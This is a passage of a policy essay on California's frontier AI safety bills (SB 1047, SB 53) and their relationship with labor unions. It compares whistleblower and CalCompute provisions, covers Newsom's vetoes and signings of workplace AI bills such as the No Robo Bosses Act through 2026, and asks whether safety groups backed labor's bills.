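
### Where the positions part

The dispute over the unions' motives matters to how we judge the alliance. If the unions sincerely feared a catastrophe, the sponsors did not exploit them, since SB 1047 offered what they wanted. But if they mainly distrusted AI companies, Ball had reason to expect them to push for much broader laws next time, though Alexander would have welcomed their support in either case.

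The evidence on motives is mixed even for Hollywood. Alexander thought SAG-AFTRA's letter to Newsom made the union sound willing to support almost any bill against AI, but he saw a more specific interest in existential risk in the artists' letter. Ball's description fits Adam Conover, who supported the bill while dismissing much of the talk about a robot uprising. It fits SAG-AFTRA poorly, because a union that liked anything harmful to AI would probably not have negotiated a contract that lets studios use digital replicas with consent and pay. The Iron Workers' and SEIU's reasons are unknown, so it is impossible to say whether the description fits them.

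The sides also differ over what safety groups owe the unions in return. Someone who believes SB 1047 protected workers along with everyone else may think safety groups owe nothing more. A union that backed the bill as a favor, or as a first step, would expect help with its own bills. Alexander's essay argues for the alliance but names no workplace bill that safety advocates should support. The September letter asking Newsom to sign both SB 1047 and AB 2013, the bill on training data, shows that some groups were willing to link the two agendas. But signing a joint letter takes little effort. Lobbying for a bill like SB 1220, or later the No Robo Bosses Act, would be a better test, because a safety group would have to spend money and use its political influence on something outside its own mission.

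A final question is whether labor provisions win or lose votes. Ball objected to the laws a broad alliance would pass, but he thought the alliance "could even work", given public opinion about AI. SB 1047 was popular without labor provisions. According to Alexander, Californians favored it by 62 percent to 25 in a poll whose wording supporters and opponents had worked out together. The bill's narrow scope did not stop other industries from opposing it. Its registered opponents in June included the California Land Title Association and the California Fuels and Convenience Alliance, neither of which represents companies that train frontier models. They would presumably have fought harder against rules on how their own members treated employees.

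The Legislature passed both SB 1047 and SB 1220, but Newsom vetoed them in September 2024. He probably would not have signed a bill that combined the two. The labor-backed AI bills he signed that month covered only digital replicas of performers, whose union had already won similar terms from the studios.

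## What SB 53 and the RAISE Act offered labor

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom convened a group of experts to advise him on regulating frontier models. They published their final report in June 2025, and Wiener built his next bill, SB 53, around their recommendations. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

SB 53 required much less of AI companies. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a September 11 hearing, describes the nearly final version. Anyone who trained a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to publish basic information about each new model and report serious safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million would also have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, or pay up to $1 million per violation.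 Late amendments had removed a requirement for outside audits.

Like SB 1047, SB 53 had no rules on layoffs, workplace surveillance or automated management. Its two specific offers to workers were protection for some whistleblowers and seats on the body that would plan CalCompute, the public computing cluster carried over from SB 1047.

### Union support and the CalCompute seats

Encode and Economic Security California Action sponsored SB 53, as they had SB 1047. The Secure AI Project replaced the CAIS Action Fund as a sponsor. Nathan Calvin, who had spoken for the Action Fund in 2024, now represented Encode.

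SB 53 had stronger formal support from unions than SB 1047. The September analysis of SB 53 lists the California Federation of Labor Unions, SEIU California and the Iron Workers' district council among the registered supporters. SB 1047's April and June lists each named only one union, and neither named the federation.

SAG-AFTRA and UFCW were not on the September list. Their absence is weak evidence of their views, because both were also missing from SB 1047's lists, and the sponsors eventually counted them as supporters. Committee staff also warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions after the previous week's amendments. The three unions may therefore have registered their support for a stronger bill than the one that passed.

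The federation and the Iron Workers had also signed Encode's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an August 7 joint letter to the Assembly Appropriations Committee. The signers argued that the bill would put the experts' recommendations into practice at little cost to developers, and that CalCompute would help academics and startups. They did not mention jobs or the labor seats, perhaps partly because the committee dealt with the state's finances. They pointed out that CalCompute would cost nothing unless the Legislature later chose to fund it. The labor seats also depended on that decision.

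If the money came, a 14-member consortium would draw up plans for the cluster. The Speaker of the Assembly would appoint three members from "impacted workforce labor organizations". The other 11 would be three people from public interest groups, four from universities and laboratories, and four technology experts. SB 1047 had not guaranteed labor any seats.

But it did not give unions much power. The consortium had to report by January 1, 2027 on matters such as the cluster's cost, its management and who should use it. As under SB 1047, the report also had to recommend ways to give priority to the existing public sector workforce. The consortium would have no authority over developers' safety plans or employers. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an earlier analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection dated July 16, describes a version of the bill in which the consortium's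 members would serve without pay and the consortium would dissolve once it had reported.

It is unclear whether unions asked for the seats. The seats were in the bill by early July, and the federation supported the bill by early August. That timing is consistent with a bargain, but Wiener may also have just reused and revised a provision from the year before.

Labor was not prominent in the public campaign for SB 53. While the bill was on Newsom's desk, *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from Sen. Scott Wiener's office, quoted eight supporters, including researchers, startup founders and the head of a philanthropic organization, but nobody from a union. When Newsom signed it, Teri Olle thanked "the broad coalition of allies" in Economic Security California Action's *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53* (2025), but named only Wiener and the two other sponsors. By contrast, SB 1047's sponsors had publicized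 their union support in 2024.

### Whistleblowers in California and New York

The July version of SB 53 protected any employee of a large developer who reported a catastrophic risk or a violation of the bill. It also covered outside firms that helped the developer assess or manage such risks, and those firms' employees. A tester at a small company hired to look for dangerous abilities in a model could therefore have gone to the Attorney General with the bill's protection.

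The September amendments removed protection for contractors. Committee staff noted that this excluded outside auditors and "red-teamers", who probe a model for weaknesses. The bill now covered only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It also set a stricter standard for what they could report. In July an employee needed reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities posed a catastrophic risk, but the September version required reasonable cause to believe that they posed a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk.

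California's general whistleblower law still covered other employees who reported suspected legal violations. An engineer on a sales team who learned that her company had broken SB 53 could probably rely on that general law. But if she learned of a danger that broke no law, she would not have the protection that the July version would have offered. AI company employees had complained about this gap in 2024.

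The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups wanted the section narrower still. They argued that existing law was enough and that SB 53 would create a special standard for a single industry.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, another frontier safety bill, had passed both houses of the state legislature by September 2025. According to the committee's comparison, it protected contractors as well as employees and carried a $10,000 penalty for each violation of its whistleblower provisions. Developers had 72 hours to report a safety incident, and those that broke the transparency rules could face penalties of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat offenses.

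For people who worked on frontier models, the New York bill appeared to offer more than SB 53. That comparison may not hold for the law New York enacted, because committee staff linked to the first amended version of the bill and Governor Kathy Hochul later signed an amended act.

### Newsom vetoes the No Robo Bosses Act

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection took up SB 53 on the same day as SB 7, a bill much closer to what unions had been asking for. Senator Jerry McNerney wrote SB 7, the No Robo Bosses Act, to regulate employers' use of automated systems to manage workers. The committee's *SB 7* lists the state labor federation and the Teamsters as the bill's sponsors.

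The sponsors worried mainly that employers were letting software discipline and fire people. TechEquity Action, which also supported SB 53, described contract workers who label data and moderate content for technology companies. In interviews, some said that automated reviews had rated their work inadequate or denied them pay. Employers replied that the bill covered even simple scheduling software. They cited an estimate that requests for data and appeals could cost California businesses more than $1 billion a year.

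McNerney gave up three worker rights to get the bill through. The July version would have let workers appeal a firing, correct errors in their data and sue their employers. The final version, summarized in the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 7* (2025), dropped all three. It still barred employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone. If they relied primarily on one, a person had to review its output along with any other relevant information. Employers also had to tell workers about the systems in advance, could not use customer ratings as a system's main input for decisions about them, and faced a $500 penalty for breaking the rules. The Assembly passed the bill 45–17 and the Senate 28–9, with Wiener voting in favor.

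Thirty-seven organizations urged Newsom to sign SB 7 in an October 3 joint letter, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF)'s *SB 7 (McNerney)* (2025). Most were unions or workers' groups, including SEIU and UFCW, but EFF and TechEquity Action also signed. The signers wrote that Amazon's delivery drivers reported losing work because of traffic jams and locked apartment complexes.

Newsom vetoed the bill on October 13, two weeks after signing SB 53. He agreed that unregulated systems could harm workers, but objected to requiring notices from businesses that used "even the most innocuous tools". He thought customer ratings could be a good way to reward strong employees. He also wanted to see how well upcoming privacy regulations worked before adding a new law.

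Newsom's veto of SB 7, like his 2024 veto of the call center bill, weakens the theory that he preferred regulating uses of AI to regulating models. In his veto messages for both SB 1047 and SB 7, he objected that the rules would cover harmless or basic functions as well as dangerous ones. Each bill's author returned the following year with a narrower bill.

### The unions' bills of 2026

In February 2026, the federation's president, Lorena Gonzalez, announced plans to sponsor or support two dozen AI bills. She spoke alongside Liz Shuler, president of the national AFL-CIO, and leaders of other states' labor federations. They tied the bills to Newsom's expected run for president, Local News Matters reported. Gonzalez said union members would have little motivation to "walk precincts" for a candidate who ignored what was taking away their jobs.

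They also made the bills easier for him to sign. McNerney's new version of the No Robo Bosses Act, SB 947, dropped the advance notices and the limits on customer ratings, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in June. It kept the ban on relying solely on software to fire or discipline people, and it newly barred employers from acting on a system's output that they could not corroborate. The May version still let workers sue, but the final text left enforcement to public officials. The bill passed the Assembly 53–14 and the Senate 28–10, according to *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026), from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney.

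The layoff bill, SB 951, shrank more. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 951* (2026) describes the May version, which required employers to give 60 days' notice before replacing 25 or more workers with AI or other automation. Employers with more than 100 workers would also have had to give those affected the first chance to bid for other positions. By July, the notice rule applied only to layoffs of 50 or more workers, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 951*.

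Newsom's position also seemed to be moving. In May he said that AI would "detonate" the prevailing order, and two days later he ordered state agencies to study AI's effects on jobs and ways to help displaced workers. The committee's staff were unimpressed, noting that the order commissioned studies but gave workers no power over how employers adopted AI.

By September, nine of the unions' AI bills were waiting for Newsom's decision. CBS News' *California labor unions urge Gov. Newsom to sign AI workplace protections* reported on a rally where Nicolle Pillion, a hospital call center worker, described software that told her during calls that she lacked empathy. She thought it could distract her from a patient describing emergency symptoms.

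On September 30, the last day to act on bills, Newsom signed SB 947, SB 951 and several other labor bills. The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) called the package the strongest set of AI guardrails in the country. One of the new laws, AB 1883, bans employers from using AI surveillance to infer workers' emotions or collect data from their brains. Some of the others were modest. According to the federation, SB 951 now gives workers more information about layoffs caused by AI and orders a state study. AB 1331, which in its 2025 version would have limited many kinds of workplace surveillance, now bans AI surveillance in workplace bathrooms.

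*On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) reports that unions won seven of their nine bills. Newsom vetoed the other two, which would have protected health care workers. It is hard to say how much the unions' threats mattered, because the sponsors had also removed provisions he disliked, most clearly from SB 947.

### Whether safety groups backed labor's bills

None of SB 53's three sponsors signed the October 2025 letter for SB 7 or appeared on the supporter lists below for SB 7, SB 947 or SB 951. Only four organizations from SB 53's September list were on any of them.

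| Bill | Supporters it shared with SB 53 | Newsom's decision |
|---|---|---|
| SB 7 (list of October 2025) | California Federation of Labor Unions, SEIU California, TechEquity Action | Vetoed, October 13, 2025 |
| SB 947 (list of May 2026) | California Federation of Labor Unions, Oakland Privacy, TechEquity Action | Signed, September 30, 2026 |
| SB 951 (list of May 2026) | California Federation of Labor Unions, SEIU California, TechEquity Action | Signed, September 30, 2026 |

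Two of the four are labor organizations, and the other two work on privacy and on technology's effects on ordinary people. The groups on SB 53's list that focus on catastrophic risk, such as the Future of Life Institute and Redwood Research, do not appear on the lists for the unions' bills. The closest exception is the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organization that is not mainly an AI safety group. It registered support for SB 7, and its chief executive praised SB 53 in Wiener's roundup.

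These lists can miss supporters. The Assembly committee's June 2026 list for SB 947 left out the federation, which had sponsored the bill. But the SB 7 letter and the lists in the table come from different months and include dozens of organizations, so a sponsor of SB 53 that had formally backed all three bills would probably appear somewhere in them. The lists are much weaker evidence about informal help, such as private conversations with legislators. None of the three sponsors was listed as an opponent of SB 7 or SB 947 either.

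Wiener did more for the unions' bills than SB 53's sponsors visibly did. He voted for SB 7 in the Judiciary Committee and on the Senate floor, and for SB 951 in another committee in April 2026. But 27 other senators also voted for SB 7 on the floor, so his votes do not show that he was repaying unions for their support.

The signers sent the SB 7 letter four days after Newsom signed SB 53, when supporting a labor bill could no longer have endangered the sponsors' own. The sponsors still had a plausible reason to stay out. The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet had fought both bills, but SB 7 had also drawn opposition from hospitals, grocers, landlords, county governments and Uber, none of which was on SB 53's list of opponents. A small group that expected to sponsor another frontier safety bill would have had reason to avoid antagonizing them.
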